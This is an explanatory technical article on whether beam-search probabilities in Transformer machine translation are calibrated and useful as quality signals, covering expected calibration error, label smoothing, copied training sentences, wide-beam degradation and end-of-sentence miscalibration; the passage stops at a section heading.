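# Is beam-search probability a reliable confidence signal for translation quality? Calibration of Transformer sequence models

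## What a beam score is and what calibration requires of it

Since the mid-2010s, the dominant method of machine translation has been to use one large neural network that takes in a source sentence and can compute, for any sentence in the target language, the probability that it is the translation. A search procedure looks for a sentence to which the network gives a high probability, and the user sees that sentence, usually without its probability. The probability is available for every output with almost no extra computation, so it is an obvious candidate for a quality signal. If low probabilities went with bad translations, a user could send only those sentences to a human translator.

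Whether the number deserves that trust depends partly on calibration, the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. It also depends on ranking, a separate property that is easy to confuse with calibration.

### How a sentence gets its probability

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design that most translation systems have used since. Its encoder turns the source sentence into a series of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Its decoder produces the translation one token at a time. At each step, the decoder uses the encoder's vectors and the target tokens produced so far to compute a raw number for every token in its vocabulary, which had about 37,000 entries in the original English-German system. The softmax function converts these numbers into next-token probabilities, which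 are positive and sum to one. A special end-of-sentence token also gets a probability at every step.

The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a source sentence x and a translation y with n tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

This factorisation is exact, because the chain rule of probability applies to any distribution over sentences. Any error therefore comes from the network's estimates of the individual factors. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) gives this factorisation as the common basis of neural translation models, and the large language models that now do much translation work factorise text in the same way.

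Since nearly every factor is below one, the product shrinks quickly. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give a sentence probability of 0.12. Software therefore works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and more negative values mean less probable sentences.

### Beam search at beam size 2

Checking every possible translation is infeasible. Stahlberg points out that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of up to 20 words than there are atoms in the observable universe. Greedy search picks the most probable token at each step and never goes back. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial translations, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the k most probable extensions. The number k is the beam size, and Vaswani and colleagues used 4.

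Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, constructed a two-token example that shows the procedure at work. The correct translation is "That's awesome". For the first token the model gives "That's" 0.6 and "It's" 0.4, and with a beam size of 2 both survive. For the second token it gives "awesome" 0.6 after "That's" and "ok" 0.91 after "It's". Multiplying along each path gives

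- "That's awesome": 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.360
- "It's ok": 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364

No other continuation can exceed 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so these two fill the beam, and "It's ok" ranks first by a small margin. Greedy search would have chosen "That's" at the first step and produced the right answer.

Suppose the true rates for the first token in this example are 0.7 for "That's" and 0.3 for "It's". The paths then score 0.420 and 0.273, and beam search returns "That's awesome". The model had ranked the two opening words correctly, but the errors in their probabilities were enough to change the output. Such an error can therefore change the translation itself, whereas in an ordinary classifier, which makes one decision per input, it would change only the reported confidence.

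Beam search is not guaranteed to find the most probable sentence. Stahlberg notes that it can even return a less probable one than greedy search does. An output's score therefore describes only that output, and the search may have missed a more probable translation.

### Three rules for the score

The sum of the token log-probabilities is the simplest score, but it favours short outputs because each token adds a negative term. The usual remedy is length normalisation. One version divides the sum by the number of tokens to give the mean log-probability per token. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) calls this the most widely used correction, since it has no parameter to set. Google's engineers, in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), first used that rule, then divided by the length raised to a power between 0 and 1, and finally chose to divide by ((5 + length)/6)^α. Vaswani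 and colleagues adopted this penalty with α = 0.6.

Take two outputs. Output A has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Output B has six tokens, each with probability 0.9.

| Rule | Output A | Output B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −0.434 | −0.632 | A |
| Mean log-probability per token | −0.145 | −0.105 | B |
| Sum divided by ((5 + length)/6)^0.6 | −0.365 | −0.439 | A |

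So the choice of rule decides which output looks more confident. Google's intermediate rule, which divides by length^0.6, gives −0.224 for A and −0.216 for B, putting B ahead again. The added 5 in the final formula reduces the relative difference between short lengths, which is enough here to reverse the order. Even at α = 1, the final formula keeps A ahead, at −0.325 against −0.345.

None of these rules was designed to measure confidence. Google's engineers compared values of α by the quality of the translations beam search selected, measured with BLEU, an automatic score for overlap with a human translation. On their English-French development set, BLEU rose from 30.3 without a length penalty to 31.2 at α = 0.8. This gain supports using the rule to choose an output, but it doesn't show that a score of −0.4 means the same thing for a headline as for a clause in a contract.

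The meaning of "beam score" also varies between papers. *Tree-to-Sequence Attentional Neural Machine Translation* (2016) uses it for the plain sum, while Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, use it for the sum divided by the penalty with exponent 0.6. It is more useful to define the term broadly, as the log-probability of the translation that beam search returns, usually adjusted for length. Any result about beam scores then has to be reported with its length rule.

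### Calibration and expected calibration error

The standard definition comes from work on classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1, a share p of the predictions that it makes with confidence p is correct. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. With finite data nobody can check every value of p, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

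ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here is an invented set of 100 predictions in three bins.

| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.100. Because it averages absolute differences, it doesn't show that the model is overconfident in the two upper bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest one. It also depends on where the bin edges fall, a weakness that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so anyone who wants to know how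 far to trust these models' probabilities has to measure their calibration.

In translation, calibration is easiest to measure on next-token predictions. Researchers give the decoder the correct preceding tokens from a human translation, a setup called teacher forcing, and count its prediction as correct if it matches the human translator's next token. This prevents earlier mistakes from affecting the test, but it also makes the task easier than real use, where the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Ordinary ECE covers only the most probable token at each step, so Kumar and Sarawagi also use a weighted version that covers the whole distribution.

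Training choices affect these numbers considerably, and the most important one here is label smoothing. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other token. Label smoothing with strength α changes these targets to (1 − α) + α/K for the reference token and α/K for each other token, where K is the vocabulary size. With α = 0.1 and 37,000 tokens, the target is almost exactly 0.9 for the reference token and about 0.0000027 for each other token. A model that matched these targets perfectly would never give any token a probability much above 0.9, however obvious the token was.

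Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, tested the effect of label smoothing on an English-German Transformer under teacher forcing. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.056 without smoothing and 0.019 with it. In figures they took from the original Transformer work, smoothing also raised BLEU from 25.3 to 25.8, but perplexity, which rises as a model gives less probability to the human reference text, went from 4.67 to 4.92. Smoothing therefore improved the system's own translations while making the reference translations less probable, which is a reason to be wary of treating probability as a measure of quality.

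### Ranking is a different property

A score has ranking ability if better outputs tend to get higher values, whatever the values are. When outputs are either right or wrong, the common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

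Confidence scores can rank predictions perfectly and still be very poorly calibrated. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) has an example with three predictions at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, of which the first two are correct. AUROC is 1, and ECE with ten equal bins is 0.23. Dividing all three values by a thousand preserves their order, so AUROC is still 1, but the average confidence drops to 0.0005 against an accuracy of two thirds, and ECE rises to 0.67.

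A perfectly calibrated score can also be useless for ranking answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that assigns every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but the score cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Real signals show a milder form of the problem with constant confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of confidence in language models and found statistically indistinguishable ECE values of 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037. ECE therefore gave no reason to prefer one signal over another, yet confidence based on the model's behaviour had more than double the resolution of confidence that the model stated in words. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The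 comparison is rough because the pooled ECE values come from different sets of questions for each signal.

Label smoothing may improve calibration while making confidence worse at ranking outputs. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Müller and colleagues found that smoothing halved ECE, from 0.071 to 0.035. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained other networks on ImageNet, varying only the amount of smoothing, and found that smoothing made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When at most 1% of the answers a model kept could be wrong, the smoothed models could keep almost none. Their explanation is that smoothing lowers the top score more when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, which brings the scores of the two groups closer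 together. Their main experiments used images, and translation might behave differently. But Transformer translators are commonly trained with label smoothing, so a low token-level ECE in such a system is weak evidence that its confidence ranks translations well.

### Three questions about one number

Claims that a beam score is "reliable" can mean any of three things.

Calling a beam score reliable can mean that its value matches the true rate of correct outputs, which is calibration in the strict sense. Only the raw sentence probability could meet this standard without further conversion. Exponentiating output B's mean score gives 0.9, a typical token probability, but exponentiating its penalised score gives about 0.64, which is not the probability of any event.

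People who call a beam score reliable can mean that it ranks translations of different source sentences by quality. A user who has a thousand translated sentences and time to check fifty needs this kind of ranking. Or they can mean that the score ranks competing translations of the same source sentence, which is the only ranking beam search itself relies on.

A score that ranks candidate translations of the same sentence correctly may not rank translations of different sentences correctly, and vice versa. Suppose a greeting has two candidate translations, with log-probabilities of −1 and −2 and human ratings of 90 and 40 out of 100. A sentence from a contract has two candidates with log-probabilities of −12 and −14 and ratings of 95 and 60. The score ranks the better candidate first for each sentence, but it also ranks the poor translation of the greeting, at −2, far above the excellent translation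 of the contract sentence, at −12. Now change the ratings to 90 and 95 for the greeting and to 40 and 80 for the contract sentence. Beam search picks the worse candidate both times, yet the score ranks the two chosen outputs, rated 90 and 40, in the right order.

Beam scores are likely to be less reliable for comparing translations of different sentences than for comparing translations of the same one. Kumar and Sarawagi observe that the probability of a whole sentence is usually tiny and depends on the output's length and the source's difficulty. Rival translations of one sentence share the same source, so its difficulty doesn't affect the comparison. Differences in difficulty do affect comparisons across sources, and length normalisation solves only part of the problem.

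A common test of ranking across sources is the retention curve, which plots the average quality of the remaining translations as the least confident ones are removed step by step. If five translations have ratings of 90, 80, 70, 40 and 20 and confidence puts them in that order, average quality climbs from 60 to 70, 80, 85 and 90. A useless score leaves the curve roughly flat at 60. Xiao and colleagues used such curves to compare the beam score with measures based on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a model several times with randomly disabled units. They describe a score whose curve improves steadily as "well-calibrated", but the curve depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by a thousand would not change it, so a good retention curve is evidence of ranking ability but not of calibration.

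### When is a translation correct?

Measuring calibration requires judging each output correct or incorrect, but translations rarely allow such a clear verdict. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to each of three translations that any professional would accept, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over poor ones. Beam search returns one of the three. If "correct" means identical to a human translator's version, 0.3 may be exactly the right rate. If it means acceptable, the output is correct and 0.3 is far too low. Dividing probability among several good wordings is not a mistake under either definition, but the more good wordings a sentence has, the less probability each can get.

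Even if every next-token probability were estimated perfectly, their product would therefore be the probability of one exact wording, which users seldom want to know. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat this as an unsolved problem for all open-ended text, because when many answers are valid, there is no single target whose probability could be measured.

One solution is to set a threshold and call a translation correct if its rating reaches, say, 70 out of 100. Calibration then depends on the threshold. If 85% of a system's outputs reach 60 and only 50% reach 80, an average confidence of 0.85 is about right for a threshold of 60 but much too high for 80. Kumar and Sarawagi instead propose predicting a translation's BLEU score from samples of the model's own output and checking the prediction against the actual BLEU. Ranking tests avoid most of the difficulty because they need only a quality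 score for each translation, not a threshold.

Testing calibration requires a good measure of translation quality, and several are in use. BLEU counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a human reference translation and penalises outputs that are too short. Translation error rate, or TER, is the amount of editing needed to turn the output into a reference, relative to the reference's length. In direct assessment, human raters score each translation from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, annotators mark every error and its severity. In the scheme of *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a minor error usually counts for 1 point, a minor punctuation error for 0.1, and an output that isn't a translation at all for 25. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) is a neural network trained on past human judgements to predict a score from the source, the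 output and a reference. Some later versions predict quality without a reference, which is called quality estimation.

These quality measures can give conflicting results. *xCOMET* (2023) reports that word-overlap measures such as BLEU do not consistently match human judgements, especially those made under MQM, while neural metrics like COMET are regularly among the closest. A good translation in unexpected words can get a low BLEU score and may well get a low beam score too, since both reward predictable wording. A beam score that tracks BLEU closely could therefore match human judgements less closely.

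## Model probability compared with how people translate

One way to test a model's probabilities without a quality metric is to compare them with what human translators write. If a model gives a wording a probability of 0.05, about one translator in twenty should choose it. Checking this sentence by sentence would take too many translators, so *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) checks it in aggregate. The total probability of a model's 200 best outputs closely matched human behaviour. However, the model spread its probability over too many sentences, and some of its highest-scoring outputs were not translations.

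### The model and the translators

Their model was a convolutional network, not a Transformer. Its decoder predicts each word from a window of recent target words and a weighted summary of the source sentence. The results are still relevant to Transformers because both kinds of model convert raw outputs into a beam score by the same steps, and both are trained to raise the probability of human translations. Researchers have since tested several of the findings on Transformers, and most held.

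Ott and colleagues studied an English-French system trained on 35.5 million sentence pairs and an English-German one trained on 4.5 million. They normally used beam search with a beam size of 5 and scored translations by mean log-probability per token. Three professional translators compared the outputs with human reference translations without knowing which was which. They preferred the system's French translation 46.4% of the time and the human one 42.0%, but for German they preferred the human translation 80% of the time.

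The French system's probabilities did not reflect this near-tie. Only 20% of the tokens in its beam search output had a probability below 0.7, while tokens in the human translations had much lower probabilities. Some gap is inevitable because beam search, unlike a translator, selects for probability. The probabilities and the human preferences also come from different sets of sentences. Still, the gap suggests that the score is a poor way to rank rival translations of one sentence, since two versions can be about equally good and get very different scores.

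### Set-level calibration

Calibration is hard to test on the probability of a single sentence, because almost every exact wording is rare. Ott and colleagues tested sets of sentences instead. For each English sentence they ran beam search with a beam size of 200 and added up the probabilities of the 200 French outputs. Then they checked whether the human reference was one of the 200. If the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which people produce translations, then for any set S of translations

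share of human translations that fall in S = sum of P(y | x) over all y in S

Suppose the probabilities of the 200 outputs sum to about 0.3 for each of 1,000 source sentences. The reference should then be among the outputs for about 300 of those sentences. Ott and colleagues split the sentences into ten equal groups by this sum, and compared the sums in each group with how often the reference was among the outputs. The two matched closely, both on sentences held out from the training data and on a separate test set of news. In the group with the highest sums, the sentences were mostly very short and the 200 outputs held nearly all of the probability. In the lowest group, the reference was never among the outputs.

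This is calibration in the strict sense, and it is the study's best result for the model. But the test sums the probability of 200 outputs, and a user sees only one. Moving probability from one of these outputs to another would leave the sum unchanged, so the test can't show whether the top output's own probability is well calibrated. It also counts only an exact match with one translator's wording as a success. On the held-out sentences, the 200 outputs had 22.4% of the probability on average, but the remaining 77.6% doesn't measure how often the model translates badly.

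One source sentence, the stage direction "(The President cut off the speaker)", appears almost 800 times in the English-French training data, with 36 different French translations. That is enough to estimate how often people choose each version, and the model's probabilities closely matched those frequencies. This is close to the easiest possible case, because the model was trained on so many copies of the sentence.

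### Probability spread too thinly

On the held-out English-French sentences, beam search covered 14.6% of the model's total probability with a beam size of 5 and 22.4% with a beam size of 200. Ott and colleagues also drew random samples from the model, choosing each next token with the probability that the model gave it. Even 10,000 samples covered only 24.9%. On 500 sentences from the news test, beam search covered less, at 4.7% with a beam size of 5 and 11.1% with 200.

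Human translators also use many different wordings, so low coverage isn't a fault in itself. The set-level test even suggests that human translations fall outside the model's 200 outputs about as often as its probabilities imply. To show that the model's spread is excessive, one has to compare the variety of its translations with that of human ones. Ott and colleagues therefore hired ten translators to produce ten more translations of each of the 500 test sentences. They then computed BLEU scores between pairs of human translations of the same sentence, and between pairs of samples from the model. A lower score means that the two versions share less wording.

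| Average BLEU between two translations | English-French | English-German |
|---|---|---|
| Two human translations | 44.5 | 32.1 |
| Two samples from the model | 28.6 | 24.2 |

The model's samples differ from each other much more than human translations do, and much of the extra variety is probably of poor quality. Ott and colleagues scored each of 200 French samples against the most similar of ten human translations. The samples averaged 39.1, compared with 65.7 for the outputs of a beam of 5. However, the samples matched more of the human translations, an average of 7.4 of the ten, against 1.9 for the beam outputs. The model therefore gives probability to many wordings that people use, but also to many that resemble none of the human translations.

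This is consistent with the good set-level result. That test covers only the translations that beam search finds, and their total probability is about right. Most of the probability lies on other translations, where the model can be wrong without affecting the test.

Ott and colleagues also tested models against a known frequency by training them on data in which a fixed share of the translations had been replaced with copies of the source sentence. When the share was low, samples from the model contained too few exact copies. But exact and partial copies together matched the share in the training data, although that data contained no partial copies. The model had learned how often to copy but had spread some of the probability over partial copies. If the same thing happens with good translations, the model gives each one a lower probability than its real frequency among translators.

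A model spreads probability over translations more widely for some sentences than for others, so scores fall by different proportions, which can distort a ranking. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) found this variation with Transformers trained without label smoothing. They measured how much human translations of a sentence differ by the average number of edits needed to turn one into another, relative to their length. On an English-German test set, the more the translators differed, the less total probability the 100 best outputs tended to have (rank correlation −0.53). A low score may therefore mean only that a sentence has many acceptable translations, which is a serious problem for ranking translations of different sentences by score.

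Stahlberg and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to correct grammar, a task with fewer acceptable answers. The single best correction had 40% of the probability on average, whereas in translation even 1,000 outputs together rarely had half.

A translation model can also concentrate its probability too much. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) reused the 500 English-German sentences and their ten extra human translations to test a publicly available Transformer trained with label smoothing. They compared samples by shared words, grammatical pattern and meaning, and found that the model varied substantially less than the translators. Ten people had translated "reacted cautiously" in six different ways, while all ten samples from the model used the same German phrase. This is the opposite of the 2018 result and somewhat surprising, since label smoothing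 should flatten a distribution. The two models differ in architecture, training data and training method, so it's hard to say what caused the reversal. The direction of the error therefore has to be measured for each system.

### Wider beams and worse translations

If probability tracked quality among rival translations of a sentence, a more thorough search would produce better translations. It usually did in older statistical systems, which pieced translations together from phrase tables. The best-known evidence that neural systems behave differently comes from *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017). Koehn and Knowles varied the beam size of recurrent networks, the type of translation network that came before the Transformer, for eight language pairs. Wider beams found more probable outputs, but in almost every case BLEU peaked and then fell. The peak came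 at a beam size of 4 for Czech-English and around 30 for English-Romanian.

Length normalisation raised the best BLEU for five of the eight pairs and moved most of the peaks to beam sizes between 30 and 50, but quality still dropped beyond that. Koehn and Knowles attributed the drop mainly to shorter outputs. A few months earlier, *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) had already reported that very large beams do worse, and credited Tu and colleagues with the same observation.

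Ott and colleagues also saw the loss, and in one of their experiments short outputs could hardly explain it. They drew up to 10,000 samples per sentence and kept the most probable one. With more samples, the one they kept became more probable, but its BLEU score eventually fell. The outputs became only slightly shorter. BLEU's penalty for short output, which multiplies the score, went from 0.975 at 300 samples to 0.966 at 10,000.

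### How a copy gets a high score

Ott and colleagues found the cause in the training data. Developers collect much of this data from the web, where a supposed translation sometimes just repeats the original. In their data sets, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the "translations" were copies of the source, meaning that the two sentences shared at least half of their distinct words.

A model trained on such data learns that a translation occasionally begins with the first word of the source. It gives that word a low probability, roughly equal to the share of copies in the data. A narrow beam drops the word immediately because enough ordinary openings score higher, but a wide beam keeps it. The second and third source words are still somewhat uncertain. After about three, the model's predictions become almost deterministic, because a target sentence that begins by copying the source nearly always continues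 to copy it. A real translation keeps losing probability because several words would be acceptable at many points, so over enough tokens the copy can become more probable than the translation.

*Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Yang, Lee and Tadepalli, 2024) gives an example of this kind of competition between candidates. A multilingual Transformer had to translate a short French sentence, meaning "We now have an excellent relationship", into German. Its training data paired each language with English but never French with German. The table shows the log-probabilities of three candidates as they grew longer.

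| Tokens so far | German translation | English translation | Copy of the French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.44 | −4.10 | −4.13 |
| 3 | −2.22 | −4.20 | −4.36 |
| 7 | −5.73 | −5.70 | −5.53 |

After two tokens, the German candidate was about fourteen times as probable as either rival. After seven, it was less probable than both, although the French copy still lacked its closing punctuation. With a beam size of 5, beam search discarded the English and French candidates early and returned the German sentence. With a beam size of 20, it kept them and returned the English sentence. Length normalisation would not have helped, because the English and German sentences have the same number of tokens.

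Across the whole test set, the share of French-to-German outputs that were in French rose from 29.4% at a beam size of 5 to 45.5% at 20. These outputs were nearly word-for-word copies of the source, with an average BLEU of 85.3 against it. Yang and colleagues suspect poor calibration in the later steps. The model had never seen the two languages paired, so its copying may not come from copies in the data. Adding a language-identification program to the search raised German-French BLEU at a beam size of 20 from 14.3 to 20.7.

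The problem was milder in the English-French system of Ott and colleagues. Copies made up 2.6% of the output with greedy search, 2.9% at a beam size of 5, 3.2% at 10 and 3.5% at 20, all above the rate in the training data. To isolate the cause, the researchers added copies to a small English-German collection that had none. When 1% of the training translations were copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points at a beam size of 20. When 10% were copies, it fell by more than half at every setting except greedy search.

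Ott and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they cleaned the training data by scoring all sentence pairs with a model trained on the small copy-free collection and discarding pairs with low scores. Second, they left the model unchanged and deleted any finished output that shared half or more of its words with the source. Each remedy greatly reduced the loss from wide beams, and together they raised BLEU by 0.5 points over the original system. On the small copy-free collection, BLEU kept improving as the beam widened. Ott and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise is at least partly responsible for the loss. Other researchers have blamed miscalibrated token probabilities, and both explanations could be true.

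### A perfect model could still return a copy

A copy of the source sentence can be the most probable output even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that 1% of the training translations are copies and that a sentence has 150 equally common good translations. A model that reproduces the data perfectly gives the copy a probability of 0.01 and each good translation 0.99/150, or 0.0066, so the copy ranks first. Ott and colleagues raise this possibility, and *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) puts the threshold at about 100 equally probable translations. A long sentence can easily have that many. Calibration of this kind concerns how often a sentence appears as the target in the training data, not whether it is a good translation. The excess spread worsens the problem by further lowering the probability of each good translation.

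Other experiments confirm that untranslated copies are unusually harmful. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, added several kinds of bad data to the training set of a recurrent German-English system. Adding copies equal to 5% of the clean data cut BLEU from 27.2 to 17.6, while the same amount of mismatched sentence pairs lowered it by only 0.7 points. The same copies lowered the score of an older statistical system by just 0.2 points.

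Transformers have the same weakness. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, trained some on data with varying shares of copies. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, beam search with a beam size of 5 returned copies about half the time. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws many samples from the model and returns the one most similar, on average, to the others, reduced this to below 10%. A copy may be the most probable single sentence, but it has little in common with the many translations that share the rest of the probability. So the model contained the information needed to avoid copies, but the probability of the top output didn't convey it. Müller and Sennrich admit that the setting is artificial, because developers can easily remove copies from their data.

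It is less clear how far newer systems share the problem with wide beams. BLEU for Stahlberg and colleagues' translation Transformers peaked at a beam size of 4 and then dropped sharply, while their grammar-correction model levelled off without a loss. *Salute the Classic* (2024), which revisited the challenges listed by Koehn and Knowles using translators built on the Llama 2 language models, concluded that the beam problem may not apply to these translators. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) found that the best beam size for NLLB-200, a Transformer that covers about 200 languages, varied widely with the target language. But they tested no beam size above 7, because earlier work had found very wide beams ineffective.

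### Log-probability against BLEU

Ott and colleagues discovered the copies by accident while plotting samples from the English-French model. They had picked four test sentences at random, sampled many translations of each, and plotted each sample's log-probability against its BLEU score. The plots show directly whether probability ranks different translations of the same sentence. Samples with high BLEU always had high log-probability, but samples with low BLEU could have almost any log-probability. In these plots, a low log-probability was therefore a fairly reliable sign of low BLEU, but a high one was not a reliable sign of high BLEU.

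Two clusters of points show why the high-probability, low-BLEU region should be interpreted carefully. One comes from a sentence about a television series, which the model copied almost perfectly in English instead of translating it. These samples had extremely high log-probability and extremely low BLEU. Both values were accurate, but the output was useless as a translation.

The other belongs to the question "Should this election be decided two months after we stopped voting?" Some samples used the noun *élection*, as the reference translation did, and got good BLEU scores. Others used *choix* ("choice"), which is masculine where *élection* is feminine, so the words agreeing with it also changed form. These samples shared few word sequences with the reference and got low BLEU scores, even though Ott and colleagues judge them valid translations and the model gave them relatively high probability.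 The low scores are mostly a fault of the metric, though a translator might object to *choix*. The same problem affects the wider results. The French outputs from a beam of 5 averaged 41.4 BLEU against the single standard reference and 70.2 against the closest of the human versions. Some of the apparent mismatch between probability and quality therefore comes from differences in wording between translators, but this does not explain the mismatch for the copied sentences.

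## Token probabilities, the end-of-sentence marker and wide beams

Ott and colleagues traced much of the quality loss from wide beams to copied training sentences. Around the same time, Kumar and Sarawagi attributed the loss to errors in the next-token probabilities. They tested six publicly available translation systems under teacher forcing and found all six miscalibrated. They argued that because beam search multiplies these probabilities, the errors are more likely to affect the output when the beam is wider.

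Five of the systems were recurrent networks, three of them built to Google's 2016 design. The sixth was an English-German Transformer trained with label smoothing. The experiments were mainly about calibration. They also provided some evidence on how well probability ranks alternative translations of the same sentence, but did not test whether probability ranks translations of different sentences by quality.

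### Calibration over the whole vocabulary

Because beam search relies on more than the top token at each step, Kumar and Sarawagi count every token in the vocabulary, weighted by its own probability:

Weighted ECE = (1/L) × Σ over bins | Σ over tokens in the bin of P × (C − P) |

L is the number of positions in the test text, P is the probability of a token, and C is 1 if the token is the reference token and 0 otherwise. The result is the ordinary ECE of a system that samples its next token from its predicted probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one.

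Their example uses a vocabulary of three words, the first of which is correct. One model gives the words probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and another gives them 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Ordinary ECE is 0.5 for both, because both give 0.5 to a wrong top word. The paper reports a weighted ECE of 0.42 for the first model and 0.50 for the second, but the 0.42 is an arithmetic error. The terms are 0.4 × 0.6, 0.1 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which add up to 0.50, so weighted ECE doesn't distinguish the two models in this example either.

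The measure is sound, but it takes many predictions to see what it adds. Suppose two models give 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to their top three words at every position, and the top word is right half the time. In the first model, the other two words are right 40% and 10% of the time, matching their probabilities. In the second, these rates are swapped. Ordinary ECE is zero for both models. Weighted ECE is zero for the first and 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the second. The second model's probabilities for the lower-ranked words would mislead a beam search. *Full-ECE* (2024) later proposed a measure for large language models on the same principle.

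### Where the six systems went wrong

Weighted ECE ranged from 2.9 percentage points for the Transformer to 9.8 for a recurrent English-Vietnamese system. All five recurrent systems were overconfident. When the English-Vietnamese system was most confident, its average probability was 0.98 but its accuracy was 0.82. The Transformer was slightly underconfident, which Kumar and Sarawagi attributed to label smoothing.

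They had not expected errors this large under teacher forcing, because training also uses the correct preceding tokens and its objective is optimized when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The clearest cause they found was at the end of the sentence.

At every step, a decoder assigns a probability to the end-of-sentence marker as well as to ordinary words, and it stops when it produces the marker. Kumar and Sarawagi plotted the marker's calibration separately for four systems, and in all four it was much worse than that of other tokens. When the four-layer English-German recurrent system gave the marker a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the sentence ended there only 60% of the time. The recurrent systems overestimated the marker's probability, while the Transformer underestimated it.

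Attention seemed to matter for calibration too. At each step, a recurrent decoder takes a weighted average of the source vectors, and this average doesn't show whether the weights were concentrated on one word or scattered over many. Kumar and Sarawagi suspected that scattered attention would go with worse calibration, and it did in four of the five recurrent systems. In the English-Vietnamese system, calibration error was 13.0 with scattered attention and 9.0 with concentrated attention. The fifth system, German-English, showed the reverse overall but fitted the pattern for predictions above 0.8. Kumar and Sarawagi left out the Transformer, which has many sets of attention weights at once.

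### Why a small error at the end matters

The Transformer gives the end marker too little probability and yet, as the beam tests below show, loses the most from wide beams. Both results could hold if the marker gets too little probability where the sentence should end and too much in the middle of it. Kumar and Sarawagi's other plots fit this reading, since the Transformer underestimated its most probable tokens and overestimated its improbable ones.

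Suppose a translation has 20 tokens left, each with a probability of 0.7, which together multiply its score by about 0.0008. If the model gives the end marker a probability of only 0.001 at this point, the broken-off sentence outscores the complete one. As with copied sentences, a narrow beam would normally drop it, but a wide beam may keep it. The mistake barely affects weighted ECE, adding only 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, at that position. A system can therefore have a good calibration score and still give broken-off sentences enough probability to outscore complete ones.

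Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021), in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, measured how often Transformers give stopping early a higher probability than the rest of a human translation. Across all positions in the human translations, stopping was more probable at 34% of them in the best system and at 56% in the worst. Extra training against premature endings cut these rates to 3% and 17%. Perplexity on the human translations, the usual measure of fit, hardly changed, so it didn't reveal the problem or the improvement.

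In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) offer one reason why early endings get too much probability. Every training sentence ends with the same marker, whatever its length, and the network represents that marker by a single vector. Learning to make the marker likely after 20 tokens therefore makes it somewhat likely after two. The researchers gave each target length its own marker and retrained their Transformers. With a beam size of 512, the average German-English output grew from 26% of the length of the human translation to 74%. They also exempted the new markers from label smoothing, so the separate markers may not explain the whole increase.

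### One temperature or many

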